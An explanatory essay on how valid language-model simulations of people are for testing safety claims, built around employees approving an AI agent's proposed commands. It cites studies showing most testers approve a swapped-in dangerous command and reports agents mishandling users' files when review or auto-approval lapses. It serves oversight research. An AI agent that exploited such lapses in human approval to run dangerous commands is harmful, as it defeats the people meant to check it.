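# How Valid Are Language-Model Simulations of Human Error for Testing Safety Claims?

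## Simulated people, human error and safety claims

A simulated person is a language model that a researcher has prompted or trained to respond as a human would in a given role, such as a nurse, a voter or an office worker. Social scientists use simulated people in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects. Safety researchers put them into a system in the roles that real people would fill, run the system many times, and count how often it fails in each way. These counts are informative only to the extent that simulated people make mistakes the way real people do.

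### An employee who approves commands

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out computer tasks such as editing files, running commands and sending data to other services. Before a risky step, the agent shows the employee the command it proposes and waits for her to approve or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that 15 of 21 production agent systems use run-time approval by a person. The company's safety team wants to know how often a dangerous command would get through, but would rather not run an experiment on hundreds of employees.

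Human data exist for this case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

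These numbers call for some caution because Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers also had no codebase of their own to lose, so an employee guarding her firm's customer records might check more carefully. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did not, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could come from fast clickers, who reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Still, this is a measurement of people, and any simulated figure for the same task has to be compared with it.

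It was also an expensive measurement. The surprise works only once per tester, so 1,053 people yielded 1,053 observations.

### How a language model comes to play the employee

A language model by itself only continues text. To make it simulate an employee, the team first writes a role prompt saying that she works in accounts, has been there eight years, knows a little about the command line, and is late with a quarterly report. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a surrounding program stores what has happened so far (forty approvals, an impatient message from her manager) and puts it, or a summary of it, back into the prompt. In a loop, the program gives the model the text on the employee's screen, the model writes a reply such as "approve" or "refuse", and the program carries out the reply, records it and moves to the next screen. One simulated working day consists of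 two hundred of these rounds, with a dangerous command in the sixtieth. The team can then vary the role prompt to produce five hundred more simulated days.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, distinguish this prompting from training the model on material about a person or a population. They also warn that small choices, such as the wording of the persona or the way the program shortens the memory, can dominate the results without being noticed. That could happen here, because a role prompt that mentions dangerous commands gives away what to look for, and Anthropic's testers did not know what to look for.

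The method appeals mostly for practical reasons. Simulated employees are cheap and quick, and the team can wipe their memory and surprise them again. They also let the team study situations that nobody could responsibly stage. Hettinger, Kirlik and colleagues (2015) made this argument for older kinds of computer simulation in *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems*. Their example is a petrochemical plant, where cutting staff and degrading communications just to see what happens would be logistically impossible and ethically untenable.

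The "sociotechnical system" in their title means people, technology and organisation working together. The idea goes back to the early 1950s, when researchers at the Tavistock Institute studied the arrival of new machinery in British coal mines. On this view, safety depends on how these parts interact, not on the employee or the agent alone, and investigators who name "human error" as the root cause of an accident have often stopped looking too early.

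Errors in handling approval prompts depend partly on the user's circumstances. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. Auto-approval was involved in 80. Some users had switched to a mode that allows every action without asking, because they otherwise had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that practitioners also watch an agent more or less closely depending on risk, trust and time pressure. A simulation that presents an employee with a prompt, but includes no deadline and no history of harmless prompts, therefore leaves out much of what produces these errors.

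### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Human error is an action or omission by a person that departs from what the task or situation required. The psychologist James Reason concedes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that no definition is universally agreed, but most people accept that error involves some kind of deviation. Reason sorts errors by intention. A slip is doing something other than what one meant to do, a lapse is forgetting part of what one meant to do, and a mistake is carrying out a wrong plan as intended.

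All of these can let the same dangerous command through:

- The employee reads the command, decides to refuse it, and presses the key she has pressed sixty times that morning. This is a slip. Reason calls this sort a strong habit intrusion and puts it at roughly 40% of absent-minded slips.
- She decides to check that a backup exists before she approves. A colleague interrupts, and when she comes back she approves without having checked. This is a lapse.
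- She sees a command that runs a file called setup.py, takes it for a routine installation, and approves it. The script could contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* uses this very command to illustrate uninformative prompts. It is a mistake, and in Reason's finer division a rule-based one: she applied a rule that normally works ("setup scripts are fine") and missed the signs against it.

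Another of Reason's categories, non-detection, probably covers a good part of Anthropic's 86%. In non-detection, which he groups with slips and lapses, a person inspects something and fails to see the problem. This happens more often when she is tired, in a hurry, or not expecting a problem there, as is the case after fifty harmless prompts.

The distinction matters for simulation because language models learn from text, and some kinds of error leave more evidence in text than others. Mistakes leave the most. People write down their wrong beliefs, argue for them on forums, and explain them afterwards in incident reports, so a model's training data has a fair chance of including both the bad rule and the reasoning behind it. A slip may leave a visible result, such as a mistyped word, but the text doesn't record the finger movement that caused it. *What do family physicians consider an error?*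 notes in its review of definitions that Reason associates lapses with internal failures of memory. Lapses leave the least evidence, since a forgotten step usually leaves no trace.

A text model has no body, so it lacks some physical causes of human error, such as fatigue, slipping fingers and eyes that skip a line. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that training data reflect what people say on the internet more than what they do in the world. A model told that it is exhausted can write as exhausted people write, but this does not show that it also overlooks what they overlook. The team running the simulation could add slips by hand, for example by flipping 2% of the replies at random, but the simulation would then only reproduce the error rate the team chose.

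Researchers who want a simulation to make motor and memory errors have had to model the sources of those errors explicitly. In *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave their simulated typist noisy finger movements, imperfect vision and a decaying memory, each with its own parameters fitted to human typing data.

A simulated employee could still show something like the human decline over a session. Reason thinks that in nearly all errors, something needed for correct performance is missing and the mind falls back on a response that is frequent and familiar in that context. A language model also tends to produce the likely continuation, so fifty approvals in a transcript may well make the fifty-first more likely. But the resemblance would have a different cause, which Anthis and colleagues call "alienness", and the difference would show as soon as conditions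 changed. For example, a coffee break might restore a tired employee but not the model, which would reset if the transcript were cleared.

### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a statement that a system is acceptably safe in some respect, offered with evidence. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and increasingly in AI, developers assemble such claims into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Simulated people could supply evidence for quite different claims, and it helps to have them side by side for the approval prompt:

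- Possibility claim: an employee can approve a command that deletes the customer database, believing it to be a clean-up.
- Comparison claim: employees approve fewer dangerous commands when the prompt describes the effects than when it shows only the command.
- Rate claim: employees at this company approve about 86% of dangerous commands.
- Upper-bound claim: employees approve fewer than 1% of dangerous commands.

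A possibility claim requires the least from a simulation, because a single convincing case is enough to establish it. Strictly, it is a claim of danger, but safety work usually starts from one. Once the simulation has found a case, someone who knows the work can judge from the prompt whether a colleague would fall for it, and a false alarm takes up an hour of somebody's time. *DoubleAgents* (2025) uses simulated respondents in roughly this way, to bring up awkward scenarios early so that users can refine what they delegate to an agent.

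To support a claim comparing two designs, a simulation must get at least the direction of the difference right, though its absolute figures for both designs may be wrong. Driving-simulator researchers say a simulator has relative validity when a change has the same effect in the simulator as on the road. For example, drunk drivers perform worse in both, even if the raw numbers disagree. Absolute validity, as *Beyond Basics* explains, requires that drivers' measurements in the simulator not differ statistically from those on the road. A comparison also needs a stated baseline. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims frequently state that a system is "no worse than" another without establishing how safe that other system is.

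A rate claim requires knowing the actual rate for these employees under these conditions. An upper-bound claim requires still more evidence, because it rests on seeing no failures. If a failure has probability *p* and trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, it takes 299 trials without a failure to push that chance below 5%, a figure Kaur (2026) derives for safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. At a failure rate of 0.01%, it takes about 30,000 trials.

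Trials with simulated employees bound the failure rate of those simulated employees. If they are more careful than real employees, running more trials tightens that bound without showing how often real employees fail. Simulated people are still most tempting here, because researchers can afford 30,000 simulated trials but not 30,000 human ones.

The order from possibility to upper bound is rough, because accurate rates allow a comparison between two designs only when the rates for both are known.

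### Five ways to be right or wrong

A simulation can match human error in some respects but not others, so the question of whether simulated people err like real ones is too broad to answer. At least five respects matter for safety.

The average rate is the obvious one: do simulated employees, taken together, refuse about 14% of dangerous commands, or 60%?

A simulation can match the rate of human error but get the kind of error wrong. Suppose simulated and real employees both let 86% through, but the simulated employees do so because they believe the agent's explanations and the real ones because they do not read them. A team that acted on the simulation would rewrite the explanations, which would not help because real employees would still not read them.

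Simulated people also tend towards homogeneity, meaning that they behave more alike than the people they stand for. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that assessed variance found less of it in simulations than in human populations. The spread between people matters because an average refusal rate of 50% could mean that every employee refuses half the time, or that half of them always refuse and the rest never do. In the second case, a dangerous command always gets through if it reaches an employee who never refuses, so it makes sense to find out who those employees are.

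Dependence between people's errors differs from spread, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose two employees check each command, and each misses one dangerous command in ten. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same dangerous command one time in a hundred. If they are confused by the same commands, both can miss as many as one in ten. Real colleagues' errors are not independent either, because they share a screen layout and a training course, but simulated colleagues who all run on one model share far more.

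The last respect is the response to a changed condition, such as a new warning, a tighter deadline or a longer session. Comparison claims depend entirely on this response, and people can respond in surprising ways. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote their own permission rules in advance. The design blocked fewer of the agent's excessive actions than plain human approval did. The rules reduced the number of prompts about such actions, but they mostly handed decisions back to users at run time, and users then approved a larger share of those they saw. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 at the prompt. A simulation that matched the approval rate under the old design might have predicted either this result or the opposite.

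Most published simulations do not report on these respects separately. Their main support is face validity, meaning that the simulation looks right to someone who knows the field. Engineers have an established procedure for judging face validity. In *Face Validation in Large-Scale Simulation Projects*, Öztürk describes experienced people examining a model and deciding whether it is reasonable enough, often because data are scarce. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations in which language models interact as people. According to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), believability was the primary test in 22 of them. The same reliance on plausibility appears in human reliability analysis, the engineering practice of estimating how likely people are to fail at safety-relevant tasks.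 *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) notes that earlier simulations in that field produced "behaviorally plausible" interactions.

Experts can help reject bad simulations, for example by noticing that a simulated accounts clerk shouldn't comment knowledgeably on shell syntax. But looking plausible doesn't show that a simulation is accurate in any of the five respects. Rate, spread, dependence and response are properties of many runs, so a reader can't judge them from one transcript. The kind of error is visible in one transcript, but the reader has only the reason the model wrote down, and a language model would produce a fluent reason for approving a command whether or not real employees approve it for that reason. An expert could read ten transcripts from a simulation in which 14% of employees refuse, and ten from one in which 60% do, and find all of them believable.

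## Repeating known human experiments with simulated participants

Comparing a simulation's results with those of a published human experiment is a harder test than asking an expert whether the simulation looks right. A researcher divides simulated participants among the experiment's original conditions, gives them the same materials, and runs the original statistical analysis on their answers. For example, in an experiment on whether people assign more blame for a harm that looks intended, half the simulated participants read about an intended harm and half about an accident, and all rate the blame on the scale the human participants used.

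The simulation can match the human result in direction (blame goes up in both), in order (across many experiments, the treatments that moved people most also move the simulated participants most) or in size. In the large tests so far, simulations match direction and order fairly well but size poorly.

### Hundreds of effects at once

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73–81% of the main effects (the difference one factor makes by itself) and 46–63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another (a warning might help novices but not experts). The simulated effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones. Where the original experiment had found no effect, the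 models produced a significant one in 68–83% of cases.

That last figure is a serious problem for safety work. Suppose a team tries 100 changes to its approval prompt, and 50 of them affect real employees. At these rates, simulated employees would show a significant effect for about 38 of the 50 changes that matter and about 38 of the 50 that don't, so the team would learn almost nothing from significance alone. The situation is probably somewhat better than this, because some published null results are real effects that the human samples were too small to detect, and because the size of a simulated effect may be informative even when its significance is not.

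In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li Ning, who led the work, attributes the inflated effect sizes to models being less noisy than people. Human participants are distracted by other thoughts, whereas a model stays essentially the same from one call to the next, so its answers vary less within each condition. Standard effect sizes divide the difference between conditions by that variation, so the same difference gives a larger effect size when answers vary less.

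The same article describes how the team adapted the original materials for the models and added explanations. Li Ning compares this to working with people: "sometimes they skim and miss key information, so we highlight it." Highlighting is sensible in a study of workplace judgements, but in a study of approval prompts it would remove the error being counted, which is skimming and missing key information.

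*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tests how well GPT-4 predicts the order and size of effects in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would respond to each version of the materials, and the researchers compared 476 simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, which matched or exceeded that of human forecasters. The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It again finds strong correlations, but the simulated effects are systematically too large. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, commenting on that version, estimates that they are about twice the real size.

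Doubling every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged, so a correlation can't show this kind of mistake. It is evidence about ranking, which a team needs when it has twenty possible warnings and can test only three on people. But part of a correlation across 70 experiments comes from differences between topics, and twenty warnings for one prompt all share a topic. A closer comparison is the megastudy, a single large trial of many treatments aimed at the same outcome. The *Nature* version reports lower correlations on 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though they are still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

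These models are several generations old, so the exact percentages are out of date. Larger models tend to replicate more experiments. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) ran 11 models on nine laboratory experiments from operations management. A small Qwen model failed on six of the nine, while the largest Qwen model succeeded on seven. Nearly every model still failed on at least one, most often an experiment on how waiting time affects what customers buy.

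### Simulating particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to simulate specific individuals instead of a population. An automated interviewer interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. For each person, the researchers put the full transcript in a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The participants and their simulations then completed the same questionnaires, economic games and five experiments. The participants repeated all of these tasks two weeks later.

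This second round produced the study's best-known figure, that the simulated people predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated them. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, a simulated person chose the real person's answer 68.85% of the time and got the other 31% wrong. The real people repeated their own earlier answer 81.25% of the time, and 68.85 divided by 81.25 is 0.85. The division is fair, since nobody can be expected to predict answers that people give partly at random. A prompt containing only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on this ratio, so the two-hour interview added about 14 percentage points.

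Rare behaviour also has little effect on a score like this. Suppose 2% of employees would paste a password into a conversation with the company's agent, and 97% of employees behave the same way on a retest. A simulation in which nobody pastes a password would be right about 98% of employees, so it would be 101% as accurate as the retest despite missing every error.

Olivier Toubia and colleagues build similar "digital twins" from people's survey answers instead of interviews. Park and colleagues have since compared surveys with interviews in a revised version of their study, run on Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The two predicted attitudes equally well, and combining them worked best. The combination matched people's answers 73% of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time.

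Newer models still inflate effects, however. Across the five experiments, the simulated effects were a median of 8.2 times too large when the prompt contained only demographics, and 4.9 times too large with interviews and surveys combined. Li Ning's explanation probably covers only part of this. On the attitude survey, the demographic simulation's standard deviation was 70% of the human one. If the spread of answers in the experiments was reduced by the same proportion, that would inflate effects by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The rest would have to come from experimental conditions changing simulated participants' answers too much.

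One of the five experiments had no detectable effect on the human participants. The two simulations that included interviews reproduced this result. The demographic simulation produced a significant effect, and the survey-based simulation produced a significant effect in the opposite direction.

The economic games, in which people made choices with real money at stake, are the study's closest measure to observed behaviour, and adding interviews and surveys to the prompts did not make the simulations more accurate on them. Always predicting the average human choice would give an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompted simulations had errors of 0.27 to 0.29, while participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they were retested. Park and colleagues attribute the simulations' errors to "hyper-rationality", meaning that simulated players lean more towards the choice that maximises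 earnings than real players do. Interviews and surveys reduced the seven other distortions they measured, but not this one.

### Simulated people who know too much

A bias towards correct answers is a particular problem when a model is simulating people who make mistakes. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) found an extreme early case in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They ran four classic experiments on GPT models, and the largest model did well on three. In a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, for example, 75 of 100 simulated participants kept giving electric shocks to the end, compared with 26 of 40 people in the original.

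The fourth experiment tested the wisdom of crowds, in which people estimate a quantity, such as the number of bones in an adult body, and their individual errors partly cancel out. Simulated crowds from the newest models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, had almost no error to cancel. The median answer was exactly right, and at least half of the simulated participants gave it. For example, most answered that aluminium melts at 660 °C.

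Aher and colleagues called this the hyper-accuracy distortion. Earlier GPT models did not seem to have it, and the researchers suspected that training for truthfulness had introduced it. They also asked GPT-4 for a story in which five-year-old Alice estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. In the story, Alice divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and gets 3,982 hours.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its results don't prove that a 2026 model would still simulate participants who all know the melting point of aluminium. Newer evidence shows the same tendency towards ideal answers when models make choices. Park and colleagues found hyper-rational players in Opus 5.5, and Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared two kinds of model directly in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100, and compared everyone's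 choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff.

The choices of the leading reasoning models, whose training includes working through mathematical problems, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that agent's choices. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the agent's, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to choose differently from it. The leading conversational models, which lack that training, had correlations below 0.5 with the agent, but they were not much like people either. The closest match to the human choices, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with them.

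Conversational models make different errors from people, so the fact that they make errors isn't enough reason for a team to use them as simulated employees. A person can reasonably turn down a gamble with a higher expected payoff because they prefer safer money. It is much harder to defend changing a choice because the options appear in a different order or the same outcomes are worded as losses. Conversational models were swayed by order and wording far more than people were. In this respect, people resembled the reasoning models.

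Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes. This changed the leading conversational models' choices dramatically and the reasoning models' only moderately. Employees learn the risk of approving commands in a similar way, from a run of harmless prompts, so the team's choice of model could largely determine how much less careful its simulated employees become over a session. The experiment tested 2025 models on only three basic pairs of gambles, so it is weak evidence of how any particular model would behave today.

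*SimBench* (2025) seems to conflict with this result. It scored 45 models on how well they reproduce the answers of human groups in 20 datasets, and the better simulators also tended to be better at knowledge-heavy reasoning. Both results can be true if knowing what people do and choosing as they do are separate skills. A model may know that most people misjudge a certain gamble and still judge it correctly when asked to play one of those people.

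A team could exploit this by asking the model for a forecast ("what share of employees would approve this?") instead of running a simulated employee. Forecasts can be reasonably accurate. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature. But a forecast doesn't let the team watch the failure happen, which was much of the reason for simulating.

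### Experiments the model has already read

A simulation can also match a human result because the experiment is described in the model's training data, which include journals, textbooks and many retellings of famous experiments. A model that recognises an experiment can repeat the published outcome, and its success would then not show whether it can predict responses to an approval prompt that nobody has yet tested on people.

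The simplest safeguard is to use experiments that appeared after the model's training data ended. The *Nature* version of Hewitt and colleagues' study did this, and the correlations remained high, so recall of specific papers can't explain most of that result. Cui and colleagues' study also provides evidence against recall. Its models mostly got null findings wrong, but models reproducing the papers from memory would have got them right, at least where the papers gave them any prominence. The safeguard weakens as experiments are added to training data. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) trains on 63 studies from the archive that Cui and colleagues released, so those studies can no longer be used to test that model.

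Another approach is to change the experiment so that the remembered result is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SILICA that does this. It includes the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people commonly reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who follows the incentives should refuse offers of 33 and 37, even though the textbook response is to accept them.

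Only one of twelve models set its acceptance threshold where the new payoffs required. Two moved theirs part of the way, and two in the wrong direction. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which follows the human rule from the original game but loses points in the new one. Qwen3-8B accepted everything in both versions, including offers of 10 when refusing would have earned it 40.

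A second game gave clearer evidence of memorization. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, people often betray their partner in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the better move. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but betrayed its partner in 32% of the final rounds.

Researchers can also mistake other effects for memorisation. In a game where 24 simulated players must agree on a common name, the players run by several models agreed from the first exchanges. Bin Tareaf at first attributed this to recall, but every player had seen the same ten names in the same order. When he shuffled the list for each player, most models still converged, but more slowly and with some visible negotiation.

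SILICA found two further problems that matter for approval prompts. Reversing the order of two listed actions, with no other change, lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. A simulated employee choosing between "approve" and "refuse" could be just as sensitive to which comes first. The other problem appeared in a ten-round game where four players pay into a common pot. Eight of eleven models matched human contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Human contributions fall over time, while seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the start. A simulation with this flaw might match employees' refusals early in a session but miss the decline that Anthropic measured.

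The twelve models were all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these results don't show how the leading models behave. Bin Tareaf also had no people play the altered games, and people might not follow the payoffs either. Some would surely refuse an offer of 45 because it is less than half. A model that passes is responding to the game it was given, but we would need new human data to find out whether it responds as a person would.

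### The case for the method, applied to error

According to Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico*, Anthis, a prominent advocate of simulated participants, grants that they often give biased, sycophantic or insufficiently varied answers and generalise poorly to new settings. Advocates still favour using them to test assumptions cheaply, run pilot studies, estimate how many participants a human study needs, and add statistical power to human samples. The first two uses suit research on error well, because a pilot there mostly has to support claims that an error could happen.

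Estimating sample sizes from simulations is riskier. Park and colleagues warn that inflated effects lead to studies with too few participants. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/*d*² people per condition, where *d* is the difference between conditions in standard deviations. In one of their five experiments, the effect was 0.40 among humans and 1.48 among the original interview-based agents. A study would need 100 people per condition to detect the human effect, but only about eight to detect the agents' effect. A team that recruited eight per condition would probably miss the human effect and might conclude that a useful warning doesn't work.

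A more serious problem is that the large replications mostly measured attitudes, judgements and stated intentions, not errors. According to Tsinghua University's account, Cui's team chose scenario experiments because the situations are made up, so participants need no personal experience of them. This suits a language model, but it leaves out the conditions under which an employee slips, which are hard to recreate in a questionnaire. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) adds that earlier simulations mostly dealt with areas that have observable outcomes, immediate feedback or clear objectives. Security decisions often have none of these, and an employee who approves a bad command may not find out for weeks.

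A scenario version of the approval study would ask people whether they would approve a command that deletes the customer database if prompted. Most would presumably say no, and a simulation could match their answers perfectly. But Anthropic's testers mostly approved the command when such a prompt appeared unannounced in the middle of a session.

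## How much simulated people differ from one another

About one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. Each tester saw only one such command, so we can't tell from the study whether those testers would always refuse or all testers sometimes refuse. If some employees never refuse, a company could train them, but if everyone refuses one time in seven, it needs a better prompt.

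Simulated people tend to behave too much alike, a problem called homogeneity. This limits what the team can learn from a simulation, even though it can show each simulated employee as many dangerous commands as the team likes.

### Three kinds of spread

"Alike" can refer to different things, and studies often measure one of them while discussing another:

- Differences between people: Anna refuses more often than Ben.
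- Changes within one person over time: Anna refuses a command on Monday and approves the same command on Friday, when she is tired.
- Differences between runs: the team sends the identical prompt for "Anna" to the model twice and gets two different replies, because the model picks its words partly at random.

Differences between runs have no exact human counterpart, since nobody can put the real Anna back into Monday morning with her memory wiped.

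Repeated runs of one prompt also can't stand in for differences between people. The two workforces described earlier both have a 50% refusal rate, but everyone in the first refuses half the time, while half the people in the second always refuse and the rest never do. A team that runs one role prompt for a typical employee 1,000 times may also get 500 refusals, which would fit both workforces equally well.

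The arithmetic shows what is missing. If employee *i* refuses with probability *pᵢ*, and *p̄* is the average of these probabilities, the total variance of the yes-or-no outcomes splits into two parts:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = variance of the *pᵢ* + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

The variance of the *pᵢ* measures how much employees differ, and the other term measures how unpredictable each employee is. The total is 0.25 in both workforces. It is 0 + 0.25 where everyone refuses half the time, and 0.25 + 0 where half the employees always refuse and half never do. Repeated runs of one prompt involve only one *pᵢ*, so no number of them can show how the *pᵢ* vary. To measure that variation, the team needs many role prompts and several runs of each.

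*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) estimated a similar split for real people from a survey that put the same questions to about 2,000 Americans twice, roughly four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, the paper found that about 39% of the remaining variance was noise that changed from one occasion to the next, and 61% was stable. Only 6 of those 61 percentage points came from some people giving generally higher answers than others. The other 55 came from how each person reacted to particular questions.

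Errors may not vary between people in the same way as survey answers. But if approvals vary even somewhat like survey answers, an employee might be wary of deletions and relaxed about sending data to outside servers. A role prompt that only makes her more or less "careful" would then miss most of what distinguishes her from her colleagues.

Simulated people can be far too consistent or far too erratic. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the variance in scores, and repeated conversations under identical conditions accounted for only about 7%. This mostly shows that the models followed instructions, because the researchers chose personas of low, moderate and high intensity and so decided how far apart they would be. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a role-play model, MiniMax-M2-Her, write three self-introductions for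 each of many personas. About 83% of the variation in language was between introductions by the same persona, so the population looked varied as a whole even though the personas were hardly distinct from one another.

How much a simulated person's behavior changes over time depends partly on how the researcher structures the conversation. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found that simulated people behaved more consistently over time in structured conversations, across five models and two scenarios. If a simulated employee refuses less often as a session goes on, the session's format might therefore be the cause as much as anything resembling fatigue.

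### How much spread is missing

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies published from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those found less variance than among real people. None of the 21 explicitly claimed to match human variance. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions that depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise, and only four of these checked both the average and the variance. The sample isn't random, because the reviewers chose papers from leading conferences and highly cited work, but such papers probably check more than most.

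Their main example is a game in which everyone picks a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Human guesses cluster at 50, at 33 (two-thirds of 50) and at 66 (two-thirds of 100). GPT-4 reproduced these peaks but guessed numbers between and beyond them much less often than people do. Someone who misreads the rules and guesses 90 would fall beyond the peaks, so a study of errors that relied on GPT-4 would miss some of the players it most needs.

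Wu and colleagues sort simulations by whether their mean and variance match those of people. If only the variance is too low, they think researchers can still draw qualitative conclusions about the group, but should distrust exact proportions and the paths of individuals. If the mean is also wrong, researchers may learn nothing useful about people from the simulation.

A simulation that gets people's average attention right can easily get their error rate wrong if the simulated people differ too little from one another. Suppose employees' attention follows a bell curve, and anyone whose attention falls below a certain level misses the dangerous command. If that level is two standard deviations below the average, 2.3% of employees miss it. Now suppose the simulated employees have the same average attention but only 63% of the human standard deviation. The same level is then 2/0.63, or about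 3.2, of their standard deviations below the average, and only 0.08% of them miss the command, about one-thirtieth of the human rate.

Because simulated people vary less than real people, the rarer behaviour becomes rarer still, so simulations overstate failure where it is the usual outcome. If 14% of real employees are attentive enough to refuse, the same narrowing leaves about 4% of simulated employees refusing.

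The 63% figure was measured from survey answers, not attention. Ahn and colleagues compared the spread of simulated and human answers to each question in four datasets. The typical simulated standard deviation was 63%, 58% and 49% of the human one in three datasets and 99% in the fourth, so simulated people aren't always too alike. The fourth dataset covered only four questions from an American election survey, and its simulated answers came from GPT-3, which dates from before developers routinely tuned models to follow instructions.

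*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), by Wang, Li and colleagues, reports much more extreme figures. In their experiment, players decide how many of ten tokens to put into a common pot after seeing what a leader contributed and whether the leader had a choice. The researchers ran six versions with 100 simulated followers each, and repeated the experiment with 120 people. Average contributions in the six versions correlated at 0.915 between simulated and real players, but the researchers report that simulated responses were 20 to 300 times less variable than human ones. They don't define this measure. If it compares variances, the standard deviations were about 4.5 to 17 times smaller. The correlation doesn't reflect this difference because it uses only the average for each version, not how much players differed within it. Wang and colleagues recommend human participants for research on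 behavioural differences or on the extremes of a distribution.

Too little spread can also mislead a team about which employees need help. In an early test, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate how warmly it felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, but individual ratings varied less. Regressions relating the ratings to traits such as age or party often gave coefficients that differed significantly from those in the real survey. According to Wu and colleagues, some conclusions reversed.

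A safety team would use the same kind of analysis to test whether experience with the command line makes employees refuse dangerous commands more often. Low variance makes a wrong coefficient more convincing, though it doesn't by itself make the coefficient wrong. The standard error of a coefficient is proportional to the scatter that the regression leaves unexplained. If simulated employees scatter half as widely around the regression line as real ones, the standard error is half as large, and a wrong coefficient of the same size has a t-statistic twice as large.

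### Why simulated people are so alike

Wu and colleagues trace the problem to a model's original training to predict text, which they argue rewards common expressions and suppresses unusual ones, leaving an "average persona". This probably accounts for less of the problem than it seems to, because the training penalty is lowest when the model gives each continuation, common or unusual, a probability equal to its frequency in the text.

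If 14% of the people in the training text refuse, the best prediction gives refusal a 14% probability. Training on prediction alone should therefore preserve rare answers fairly well, as long as they appear in the text.

A more convincing cause is later tuning, in which developers train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. In the standard method, ideal tuning would multiply each answer's original share by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose 86% of employees approve and 14% refuse in the untuned model, and raters' preference for caution makes the factor for refusal 50 times as large as the factor for approval. Refusal then has a weight of 0.14 × 50 = 7, compared with 0.86 for approval, so 89% of simulated employees refuse. The tuning has shifted the average as well as reduced the disagreement.

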